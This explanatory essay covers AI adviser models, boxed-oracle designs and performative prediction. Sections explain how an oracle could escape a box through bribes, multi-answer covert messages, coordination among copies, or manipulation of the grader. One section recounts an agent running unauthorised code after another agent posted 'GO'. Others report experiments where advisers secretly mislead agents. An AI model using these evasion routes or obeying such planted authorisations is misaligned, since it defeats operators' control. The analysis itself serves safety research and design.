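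The researchers tested on 40 or 50 tasks per benchmark and ran each test three times. On the software tasks, the standard deviation between runs was 3.5 points for the advised executor's score and 7.2 for the adviser's own, so the 68% is approximate. It also comes from one pair of models in one scaffold. Still, a gain of 30 points is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

Someone could also reach 48% by having the adviser do about 68% of the tasks itself, but a run through the 50 tasks would then cost about $35, compared with $22 for the advised executor. A few pages of advice therefore gave the executor most of the adviser's extra ability for less money.

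### Knowing when to ask

The timing of the advice mattered a great deal. Sowietzki and colleagues built a small controller, ARIA, that chooses when the executor consults the adviser. ARIA can schedule a consultation before a new instruction, when progress stalls, or just before the executor delivers its result.

ARIA is a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the task's stage (one of four), the latest output (error, no error, or no output yet) and whether the adviser has already given advice. During training, the table recorded how often tasks succeeded after consulting and after not consulting in each situation. The researchers subtracted a small penalty for each consultation, about 0.03 of a solved task on the software benchmark, so consulting there was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by at least roughly three percentage points.

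On the software tasks, different rules for timing the advice produced very different results:

| Rule for consulting | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% |
| The scaffold's own language model chooses | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| At random | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| At the start, at the end and when stuck | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| ARIA's learned table | 2.78 | 48.0% |

The random rule used nearly as much advice as ARIA but recovered only about a third as many points. More than half of ARIA's consultations on these tasks came just before the work was delivered, when the adviser could review the finished work and the scaffold allowed one more round of revision. With a single consultation at the start, the success rate was only 24%, which is hard to distinguish from the rate with no advice. So on these tasks, much of the adviser's value seems to have come from checking work rather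 than planning it.

The pattern doesn't fully hold for other kinds of work. In customer service, 82% of ARIA's consultations came in the later middle part of the task. On Terminal-Bench, the simple rule of asking at the start, at the end and when stuck did as well as ARIA. Separate training runs also produced tables that differed for many situations, so the 24 entries are useful for one kind of task but don't provide a general theory of when to ask.

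Language models are poor at choosing when to consult a stronger model. When the scaffold's own model chose, it asked less than once per task on all three benchmarks, and about three quarters of its requests on the software tasks came in the final third of the work. Anthropic found similar underuse of the adviser in coding. A short reminder that the executor hadn't yet consulted the adviser raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about seven percentage points, but it had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate. On tasks where the executor would normally have first asked at its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four points, possibly because the adviser had so little to read.

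Developers can also train the executor to request help. In *SWE-Protégé*, Kon, Pradeep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to consult an expert selectively while still making all the decisions itself. According to *The Protege Pattern*, a blog post about the work, the model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and solved 42.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against an earlier record of 17.0% for small models. The post attributes the improvement to learning when to request help. Some of it may have come from learning to act on the advice or to stop repeating failed actions, a common fault of small models according to the paper's abstract.

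These results give some support to the old advice to ask few questions. When the ETH Zurich researchers made consultations more expensive for ARIA, the average number of consultations per task fell from 2.78 to 1.55 and success fell from 48% to 29%. When they allowed up to ten consultations and had the executor ask at every opportunity, it solved about 55% of the software tasks, closing 83% of the gap. A quota can reduce uplift, but it has to be very tight, because fewer than three well-timed answers per task closed most of the gap. A user who doesn't care about cost has good reason to ask for more.

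### The executor's own skill

Even with ten consultations, the executor stayed below the adviser's 62%. In many of the remaining failures, it ignored relevant advice. It also has to turn each recommendation into working commands and edits, such as writing the repair after the adviser identifies the faulty function. This probably also explains why Haiku with Opus's advice remained well below Sonnet alone.

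Anthropic notes that the gain also shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's, since the executor has less to learn from the advice. The largest gains should therefore go to executors that are skilled enough to follow a good plan but not to make one.

An adviser can also be weaker than the model it advises. Anthropic's tool requires an adviser at least as capable as the executor, but Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small models to advise much larger ones. The small model writes several versions of its advice, and the larger model attempts the task with each. Training then reinforces the advice that led to better results and leaves the larger model unchanged.

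On an income-tax benchmark, advice from a small adviser model raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The researchers had trained the adviser with a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, and did not retrain it for GPT-5.2. The test used only 25 tax profiles, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers on average. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% without advice, 52.0% with advice from the untrained adviser and 76.8% with advice from the trained one, which is stronger evidence that training mattered.

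In a translation test from the same paper, the gain depended on what the executor lacked. A trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score on translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from 33.1 to 45.8, while a human expert scored 51.6. The same adviser raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 already did most of what the advice taught.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained an adviser on an agent's past failures. A teacher model with access to the correct answers and records of the agent's attempts wrote advice that would have helped. A model with 8 billion parameters then learned to produce such advice from the question alone. Its advice raised a specialised finance agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% on a public benchmark of 220 research questions. With the advice, the agent scored slightly higher than it did on its own high-effort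 setting (56.0%) and cost 37% less per question.

Most of that advice came from a fixed menu of strategies and corrections, such as a reminder to distinguish a figure of zero from one the company hasn't disclosed. In a shopping simulation, the adviser also copied the exact size and colour options from the customer's request, and a small executor's success rate rose from 3.8% to 23.2%. This weakens the case for restricting the form of an oracle's answers to make it safe. Allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" is much stricter than allowing a menu of corrections, but even a menu that looks narrow can still supply the detail an agent was missing.

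### When the answers become training data

In all these experiments, the executor loses the benefit once the adviser is gone. An agent's developer can make the gain permanent through distillation, which means saving the stronger model's answers or actions and training the agent's own model to imitate them. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) reports that small models learned to complete multi-step tasks from a few hundred demonstrations, without asking the teacher to choose each action. *Sibyl* (2026) trains a small model both to consult a larger one and to absorb its guidance.

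If an agent depends on an oracle for every hard decision, the operator can cut off its access after a bad result. This precaution doesn't work on an agent distilled from the oracle's advice, because it no longer needs the oracle. Encrypting the advice makes it harder to collect, but the developer can still see what an agent does after receiving it and train on those actions instead.

A dispute in 2026 showed how difficult it is to enforce access rules at scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a quota on each account would have had to be low to make much difference. Anthropic argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep the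 original's safeguards. By September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had made similar charges against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). OpenAI had also accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The Chinese newspaper Global Times published a reply in June, after Anthropic had also accused Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate, but object to fraudulent access, broken terms of use and the scale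 of the copying. Tian's point that distillation is common doesn't answer the charge that fake accounts were used, though the accusers also have a commercial or national interest in pressing that charge.

### Testing the pair

A model that only gives advice can make another model's actions much more effective. In the ETH Zurich experiment, the adviser didn't edit files or run tests, but its advice raised the share of software faults the executor fixed from less than a fifth to almost half. The adviser didn't need goals of its own to do this, so being certain that an oracle has none wouldn't reduce the uplift it provides. These experiments used ordinary work, and uplift on harmful tasks needs to be measured separately, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the task being benign.

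A laboratory could miss this if it tested the two models separately. It might reasonably judge both to be low risk, since the adviser takes no actions and the executor fails at 82% of the software tasks. It would have to run them together, with well-timed questions, to find the 48%. Anthropic can do this for its advisor tool because it knows which Claude models can be paired. The maker of an oracle that answers any program over the internet can't know which executors will use it, or how good they will be next year.

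## Oracle designs that depend on a human reader

The advisers in these experiments were trying to help, as far as anyone could tell. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to get out of its box, and presents two designs for getting honest answers from it anyway. Both designs work in theory, but they rely on what happens to an answer after the oracle gives it, and an agent asking the question can change that.

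### The escape model

After someone asks a question, the oracle chooses one output from the set o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Any output from o₁ to oₙ ends the episode with an ordinary reward. The output e, which might be a bribe, a threat or a blueprint with a hidden purpose, eventually leads someone to release the oracle, which then collects the largest reward possible. The oracle "wants" to escape only in the sense that it picks the output it expects to bring the most reward, which is e.

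Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that the oracle has at least one such output, without claiming to know that every powerful oracle would. They make this assumption because a design that is safe against this oracle should also be safe against a weaker one. They also assume that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

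1. Someone asks for the value of F, a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as the number of orders the online shop receives next Friday.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. This event is called an erasure, written E. An automatic grader waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
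4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for accuracy. The escape message no longer helps the oracle, because the reward is already set at zero if people read the message, and the message can't persuade anyone if the system hides it.

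The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which here means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Suppose the shop has a 0.7 chance of 100 orders and a 0.3 chance of 300, so the expected number is 160. Under the squared-error rule, −(F − o)², the expected penalty is 8,400 for an answer of 160 and 12,000 for an answer of 100. The oracle does best by answering 160. If the grader used the size of the error instead, the average penalty would be 84 for 160 and 60 for 100, so the oracle would answer 100 and the forecast would not reflect the chance of 300 orders.

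Any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere gives a proper scoring rule, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). If the expected value of F is m, the expected score is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term that the answer doesn't affect.

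The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its expected score when one occurs. It can't change that probability, so it maximises its expected score by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the answer can't influence F.

### When the agent asks again

Operators can tell a person to wait when the screen is blank. Programmers usually write software to retry when a request returns nothing, and an agent's own model might well do the same without being told to. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid such retries. If the system hides the first oracle's answer and the agent then asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle can predict the retry. Its best answer is then E(F | E₁), but the user wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if neither answer had any influence. If each oracle's answer is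 erased 1% of the time, the agent reads the second oracle's answer in 99% of the cases in which the first oracle earns a reward.

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent asks the oracle for the chance that a supplier will sell out this week. The chance is 0.05 if nobody reads a forecast. If the agent reads a forecast above 0.5, it buys all the remaining stock, and the supplier sells out. The agent retries until it gets an answer, and each retry goes to a fresh copy of the oracle. Every copy can infer that the agent will eventually read an answer from a copy that reasons the same way.

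Two forecasts are now self-consistent. If every copy answers 0.05, the agent does nothing and the forecast is correct. If every copy answers 1, the agent buys the stock and causes the shortage, so that forecast is also correct. Under the squared-error rule, the expected penalty is 0.0475 for answering 0.05 and zero for answering 1, so copies that settle on the same answer do better if that answer is 1. Without retries, 0.05 is the only optimal answer. A known limit on retries also removes the incentive to cause the shortage in this example, because the last copy has no successor and the earlier ones can reason backwards from it.

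In *Oracle paper*, a LessWrong discussion of the design, a commenter asked why the oracle couldn't assume that the system will hide all its future answers. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world of probability εⁿ, where ε is the chance of an erasure and n is the number of questions, and that the person asking would probably be behaving very strangely in that world out of frustration. If ε is 0.01, the probability is one in a million after only three questions. An agent wouldn't get frustrated, but after hundreds of blank replies it would probably have crashed or switched to another tool, so the forecasts would describe a shop whose agent had done one or the other. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller, but the oracle learns only from erasures, so it would then have less to learn from.

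Another proposal came up in the comments on *Contest* (2019), in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. Under it, whenever the system hides an answer about the next N days, everyone stops using oracles for N days. A person who asks two or three questions a morning could tolerate that. An automated loop sending ten questions a second would have its first answer hidden after about ten seconds, on average, and if the question was about tomorrow, it would have to stop for a day.

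Questions about actions are harder still. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. In the loop, the question is what would happen if the scaffold deleted the archive folder, so after an erasure the scaffold would have to delete the folder without seeing the forecast. At a 1% erasure rate, the scaffold would take about 80 such actions over the 8,000 questions in the earlier example.

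One entry in the contest turned the counterfactual oracle into an agent on purpose. The oracle would predict which action a committee of people would recommend, and the system would carry out that action directly. After an erasure, the real committee would meet and decide. This improves on blind deletion by keeping human judgment in the hidden cases, but those 8,000 questions would require 80 committee meetings.

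The grader reads the answers even when people don't. Another contestant wanted the oracle to predict the best future posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model grading how close it came, and noted that the oracle might write text that attacks the grader. The design assumes that the grader can't be manipulated, which is reasonable for a program that subtracts two numbers but much less so for a language model reading an essay. The answers must also be hidden from logs, caches and monitoring software, since any of them could pass the answers to an agent.

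### The low-bandwidth oracle

People can read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, but the oracle must choose from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the question is which company on a list L will have the best-performing shares over the next week. If the company it chooses ranks r-th, the oracle receives a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

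The oracle's reward must depend only on its next output. If it also optimized for later rewards, it could accept a slightly worse score now to include the first part of a message that it would finish in later answers. Developers could easily break this rule by accident. For example, if an adviser answers ten questions during a task and its training rewards it only for whether the whole task succeeds, it has an incentive to plan across all ten answers.

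Separate oracles with separate rewards can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Every entry in L may be safe on its own, but the operators now read two entries together, and some pair in L × L may form a dangerous message. If nobody can grade the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of that message, and both receive the larger reward after the escape.

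This can happen without any hidden message. Suppose L is a list of maintenance jobs for the shop's servers. One job moves the only backup to a spare machine, and another wipes that machine. Each job is fine given how the servers are set up today, but doing them in that order destroys the backup.

An agent reads far more answers than a person does. A thousand five-bit answers carry 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, which is enough for about a hundred words of English or a short program. A command that downloads and runs a larger program fits in under 100 bytes, or fewer than 160 answers. An agent asking ten questions a second would collect all 625 bytes in 100 seconds. A predictor that gives probabilities to three figures has roughly a thousand possible answers, so each answer carries about ten bits and it could send the same 625 bytes in about 500 answers.

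Those figures are capacities, and the bits have no effect until somebody puts them in order and runs the result. A person would have no reason to do that with a thousand stock picks. The scaffold already does the first step, because it stores every answer in order in its history. A simple scaffold would not run the result, since it only compares numbers, but a language model that rereads the whole history at each step might.

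### Safe to read, unsafe to run

Whether an answer is safe depends on what the reader does with it. Suppose L, the list of approved answers, contains the names of 32 folders. A programmer who reads "archive" learns the name of a folder. If the scaffold has asked which folder to delete and pastes the same reply into a delete command, the command deletes the invoices in that folder. Operators who read and approved the list would have seen nothing wrong.

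K therefore also depends on the reader. Persuading a wary person to open the box might take pages of argument, but a command can be a few characters long, and "yes" is enough if the question was whether to open a network connection. In the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts that another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "the GO authorization arrived" and ran the unauthorised code. "GO" takes 16 bits in plain text, so an oracle limited to five bits per answer could spell it out in four answers.

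### How often agents follow bad advice

Robinson and colleagues tested how common this is, which a single incident can't show. Six leading models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best offer among listings that included a real scam, or choose which of four code changes to accept. GPT-5 acted as an outside adviser. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

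Without advice, each model succeeded about 70% of the time. Bad advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Models that did better without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The results for individual models are rough because there were only 24 different tasks, but the average drop is too large and consistent to be explained by the choice of tasks.

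The agents also rated the advised actions from −1 to 1, giving bad advice an average of −0.47 and good advice 0.54. They could usually tell good advice from bad when asked, but often followed the bad advice anyway. Claude Mythos 5 had a similar problem in Anthropic's tests, where fresh copies of the model recognised that a system was real much more often than the copy in the middle of the task did.

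*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found smaller but still substantial effects on ordinary benchmarks. For most of the tasks, a model that knew the correct solution wrote a plausible wrong suggestion, which the researchers added to the instructions as the user's own idea. All five models tested scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the most, from 67.4% to 36.0% on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted better, dropping only from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same tasks. Because the suggestion seemed to come from the user, some of the effect may be obedience that wouldn't extend to an adviser.

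Language models are much more likely to follow a wrong answer when it is attributed to human experts than to other models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine respondents had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When that answer was wrong and attributed to other language models, the four followed it 16% of the time in reading comprehension and 39% in moral judgment. When it was attributed to human experts, the rates were 37% and 64%. The 16% overstates the influence of other models, because the four got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong even without being told anyone else's answer.

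An agent may trust an oracle more than it would trust another language model, because the oracle's answer usually arrives as the output of a tool that somebody chose for its accuracy. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested the effect of adding a note that credited a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had previously got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unaffected. The questions were trivia and no action followed from the answers, so these rates don't carry over directly to agents.

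Training models not to flatter their users may do little to stop them from agreeing with wrong sources. In three of the open models, Kumar and Chopra found separate internal signals for agreeing with a user and for deferring to a source. Suppressing the source signal cut agreement with wrong sources by roughly 65 to 80 points, while suppressing the user signal had a far smaller effect.

Other models' opinions also do more harm than good when an agent simply adopts them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models on seven sets of questions and found that agreement among peers misled models that were initially right much more easily than it corrected models that were initially wrong. Errors can spread even without a hostile model. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave honest models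 a false passage relevant to the question, and accuracy fell by 12 to 43 points.

Developers can't simply train agents to ignore advice, because an adviser is only useful if agents follow what it says. Koyluoglu found that small executors gained more from exact instructions than from being told to reason more carefully. But bad instructions can do more damage when an agent follows its instructions more literally.

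### Ways to restore the protection

A fixed budget of questions limits the total number of bits the oracle can send. If the operators think the shortest dangerous message is 100 bytes, they have to stop before the 160th five-bit answer. The budget must cover every run that shares a memory, or the agent can save its notes and start again. Such a budget also rules out most of what people now buy advisers for, because one typical reply from Anthropic's advisor tool contains several times as much text as a thousand answers from the five-bit oracle.

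*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. The fresh copy knows nothing about the task unless the agent sends it the transcript, in which case it can read the earlier copies' answers and continue their message. The copies might coordinate even without a transcript. A commenter in the *Oracle paper* discussion described how a copy could reason that if it gives an escape message, earlier copies in its position probably did the same, so somebody may be about to free it.

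Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent collusion among AI systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints a chapter of his 2019 report with comments from 2025, he writes that collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely over many rounds and can see each other's moves. It is hard among many different systems that have restricted channels and each make a single decision without knowing the history, especially if one honest member can thwart the collusion. He adds that engineers have good practical reasons to prefer the second arrangement.

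People can build systems the way he describes, and I see no flaw in the list itself, but an agent's setup is usually much closer to the first arrangement, in which one model answers hundreds of questions that come with the history attached. An operator could send each question to one of several unrelated models at random, so that any message only one of them was writing would have gaps. The operator would then have to pay for several good models and give up the context that made the advice useful.

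When an operator asks several oracles the same question and only one is likely to be wrong, it is better to keep them from communicating. In Becker and colleagues' tests, a debate among three models, one of which had read a false passage, was never significantly better than a majority vote among three that couldn't communicate, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Debate helped only when most of the group had read the false passage.

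Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to verify each answer before asking the next question. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to the shop's billing program broke it. The agent asks the oracle which block of 32 changes contains the fault, then tests the program just before and just after that block. If the answer is correct, the agent asks which change within the block is to blame and tests again in the same way. This takes four tests, compared with ten if the agent repeatedly halved the list without an oracle, so the oracle is still useful but saves only six tests.

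Wu and colleagues' results support having agents check the answers they receive. Even agents ordered to always follow the misleading suggestion solved 50 to 61% of one set of software tasks, because they could run tests and correct themselves. A forecast, though, can't be checked until the outcome is known, so the share-price oracle could answer only one question a week, and an oracle that picks research projects might answer only one a year. Checks also miss problems they don't test for. Checking that deleting the archive frees forty gigabytes would confirm that it does, but not whether the archive was safe to delete.

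The last option is a reader that can't execute what it reads. The scaffold could accept only a number from 1 to 32, look up the matching action in a list people wrote, and discard anything else. No message could then get the scaffold to run a program hidden in it. People would still have to check combinations of actions, including 1,024 ordered pairs and 32,768 ordered triples. The oracle also couldn't suggest anything its operators hadn't thought of.

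Robinson and colleagues built a less restrictive version. One copy of the model reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. A short formula then decides between the two actions. They compared this with a plain warning that the advice might be manipulative:

| Task | Change in success with bad advice | Recovered by separate copies | Recovered by a warning |
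|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download | −50.0 points | 41.7 points | 28.3 points |
| Choosing an offer | −46.1 points | 45.0 points | 25.0 points |
| Choosing a code change | −25.8 points | 22.5 points | 0.8 points |

When the advice was good, the separate copies lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6. The formula explains much of the first loss. It lets the agent follow the adviser only if the estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5, rises above the agent's own success rate, about 0.7. With the researchers' settings, a first piece of advice with a positive rating v raises the estimate to 0.5 + 0.25v², so v has to be above roughly 0.89. The agents had rated good advice only 0.54 on average. In the shopping and code tasks, the agent makes just one decision, so later advice can't raise the estimate.

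## Predictions that change what they predict when agents act on them

An agent can also go wrong by following good advice. Even if the oracle is honest, has no goals and gives its best forecast, the forecast may turn out wrong because an agent acted on it, or right only for that reason.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. A traffic forecast can instead prevent the jam it predicts, because drivers who are warned may take other routes.

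A forecast can be useful even when acting on it makes it false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the point of predicting an illness is often to prevent it. Problems arise when the user treats an answer as a fact about the world, even though it partly results from the user's own response.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody reads. The oracle, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people read it, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*, where *b* is the unread profit and *p* is the published forecast.

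During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. If a company would make a profit of 6 with its forecast unread, a perfectly trained oracle answers 6, and publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. Under the formula, every published forecast is too low by 30% of the profit the company would have made with the forecast unread. The squared error, averaged over the 26 companies, should therefore level off at about 19.

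Asking for a name instead of a number doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. In their example, publishing the profit a company would make if no one read the prediction multiplies that profit by 1.3. A company that would have made 20 then makes 26 and overtakes the leader's 25. The question "Which company will make the most?" has six possible correct answers, because any of the top six would make the most if the oracle named it.

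The experiment covers a single forecast, but an agent may keep asking. The following calculation is an extension and doesn't appear in their paper. Suppose the agent uses an ordinary predictor that takes the latest profit as its next forecast. The agent publishes the forecast, waits for the new profit and asks again:

| Round | Published forecast | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 7.80 |
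| 2 | 7.80 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 |
| 5 | 9.92 | 10.15 |

The numbers approach a fixed point, a forecast that equals the profit it produces. Setting *p* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*p* and moving the last term to the left gives 0.4*p* = 0.7*b*, so

*p* = 0.7*b* / (1 − 0.6) = 1.75*b*

If the profit would be 6 with the forecast unread, that is 10.5. The company then makes 75% more than it would have without a forecast, but the forecast is perfectly accurate, so anyone checking the oracle's record would find no errors.

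The 0.6 is the response coefficient, which is how much the profit rises for each extra unit of forecast. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by this coefficient, so the forecasts settle only if it is below 1. If it is 1, the profit rises by 4.2 every round and no forecast is correct. If it is 1.2, the forecasts run 6, 11.4, 17.9, 25.7 and keep rising. The formula still gives a fixed point, a loss of 21, but each new forecast is further from it. A real company would eventually run out of customers or investors, but the forecasting process itself would not stop the rise.

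Perdomo and colleagues proved a general result for a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes its last version produced. Retraining settles if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The limit on the strength of this response depends on the shape of the error measure and is 1 for squared error. At or above the limit, retraining can fail to settle.

### What agents do to the response

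The response coefficient depends on how many readers act. Suppose it is 1.5 when everybody acts on every forecast. If people act on 40% of forecasts, the coefficient is 0.6 and the profit settles at 10.5. If agents replace the people and act on every forecast, the coefficient is 1.5 and the profit never settles, even though the oracle hasn't changed.

Agents also act immediately, which leaves little time for anyone to notice that the numbers have become absurd. With a coefficient of 1.2, the forecast rises from 6 to about 146 in ten rounds. Those rounds would take two and a half years for quarterly profits, but only ten seconds in a market that updates every second.

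Many copies of one model may also respond the same way. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) had four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, set prices in two simulated markets with two sellers each. When the model always chose its most probable output, all four copies behaved identically, so the researchers had to add randomness to make them differ.

When every agent responds identically, there may be no correct forecast. For example, a thousand delivery vans might each be run by a copy of the same agent, which takes the motorway unless the forecast chance of a jam is at least 0.5. A jam forms if and only if all the vans take the motorway. Any forecast below 0.5 sends them all onto it and causes a jam, while any forecast of 0.5 or above keeps them all off and prevents one. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, in which retraining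 alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Human drivers would probably have different cut-offs. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast of *p* leaves a share of 1 − *p* on the motorway. If the chance of a jam equals that share, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. When varied cut-offs make the chance of a jam change smoothly with the forecast instead of jumping, there is always at least one fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after drivers act on it.

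Several predictors can also disturb each other. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that when several decision makers predict the same outcome, their forecasts can become unstable and eventually chaotic if they adjust too quickly. However, the 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes conditions under which several learners that retrain at the same time do settle.

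### Markets made of language models

Economists have tested language models in laboratory markets where a formula turns forecasts into prices. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), six agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price in each of 50 rounds. In one market, the price was 20/21 × (average forecast + 3), plus a little noise, so higher forecasts raised it. In the other, it was 20/21 × (123 − average forecast), so higher forecasts lowered it. The fixed point, where the average forecast equals the price it produces, is 60 in both markets.

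The size of the response is about 0.95 in both markets, just under the limit. With enough memory and randomness, the models' prices moved towards 60, slowly in the first market and in quick swings in the second. The models' strategies varied less than those of human players.

Results for newer models were less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a similar market, again with a response of about 0.95 and a fixed point of 60. Each agent forecast two rounds ahead, and its earnings depended only on accuracy. When all six agents in a market ran on the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Four of those five did so in every run. Human players had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

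Bubbles formed even though the response was below 1, because the models extrapolated. If the last price was 100 and everyone expects growth of 10% a round, the forecast for two rounds later is 121. The formula then sets the next price at (121 + 3) / 1.05, or about 118. This 18% rise seems to justify an even higher forecast. So whether a loop settles depends both on how strongly the world responds to a forecast and on how strongly the next forecast responds to the world.

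Some markets of identical models were stable, and six copies of Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the six models produced them on their own. The other four abandoned their usual forecasts and followed the trend. Variety can smooth a response, as it did for the drivers, but it doesn't help much if the models that are usually stable copy the others.

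The most telling test put one other model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash began with a forecast of 60, then started predicting what the others would predict. It was more accurate than GPT-5 Mini in the same position, earning 535.5 points a round out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320.1. Gemini made the price swings worse even though it had no stake in the price, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them.

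These are artificial markets, in which a formula acts on every forecast immediately, and the models are not the strongest now available. The results show that forecasts can produce a bubble even when every forecaster is trying to be accurate, but not how often this would happen in a real market, where other traders can bet against the bubble.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Training the oracle can also reward dishonesty. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. They proved that the best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists.

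For example, suppose a forecast of *p* makes the chance that a supplier sells out 0.21 + 0.3*p*. The only honest forecast is 0.3, and its expected squared error is 0.21. A forecast of 0.15 lowers the true chance to 0.255 and has an expected squared error of 0.201. A predictor trained to get the best score would therefore output 0.15 even though its own estimate of the chance was 0.255. The lower forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

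Better scoring rules solve part of the problem. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, if there is a known limit on how strongly the world responds to the forecast. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others, so a trained model might be accurate near two thirds and inaccurate near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error in general. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already introduced a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for yes-or-no questions in a model that includes audits.

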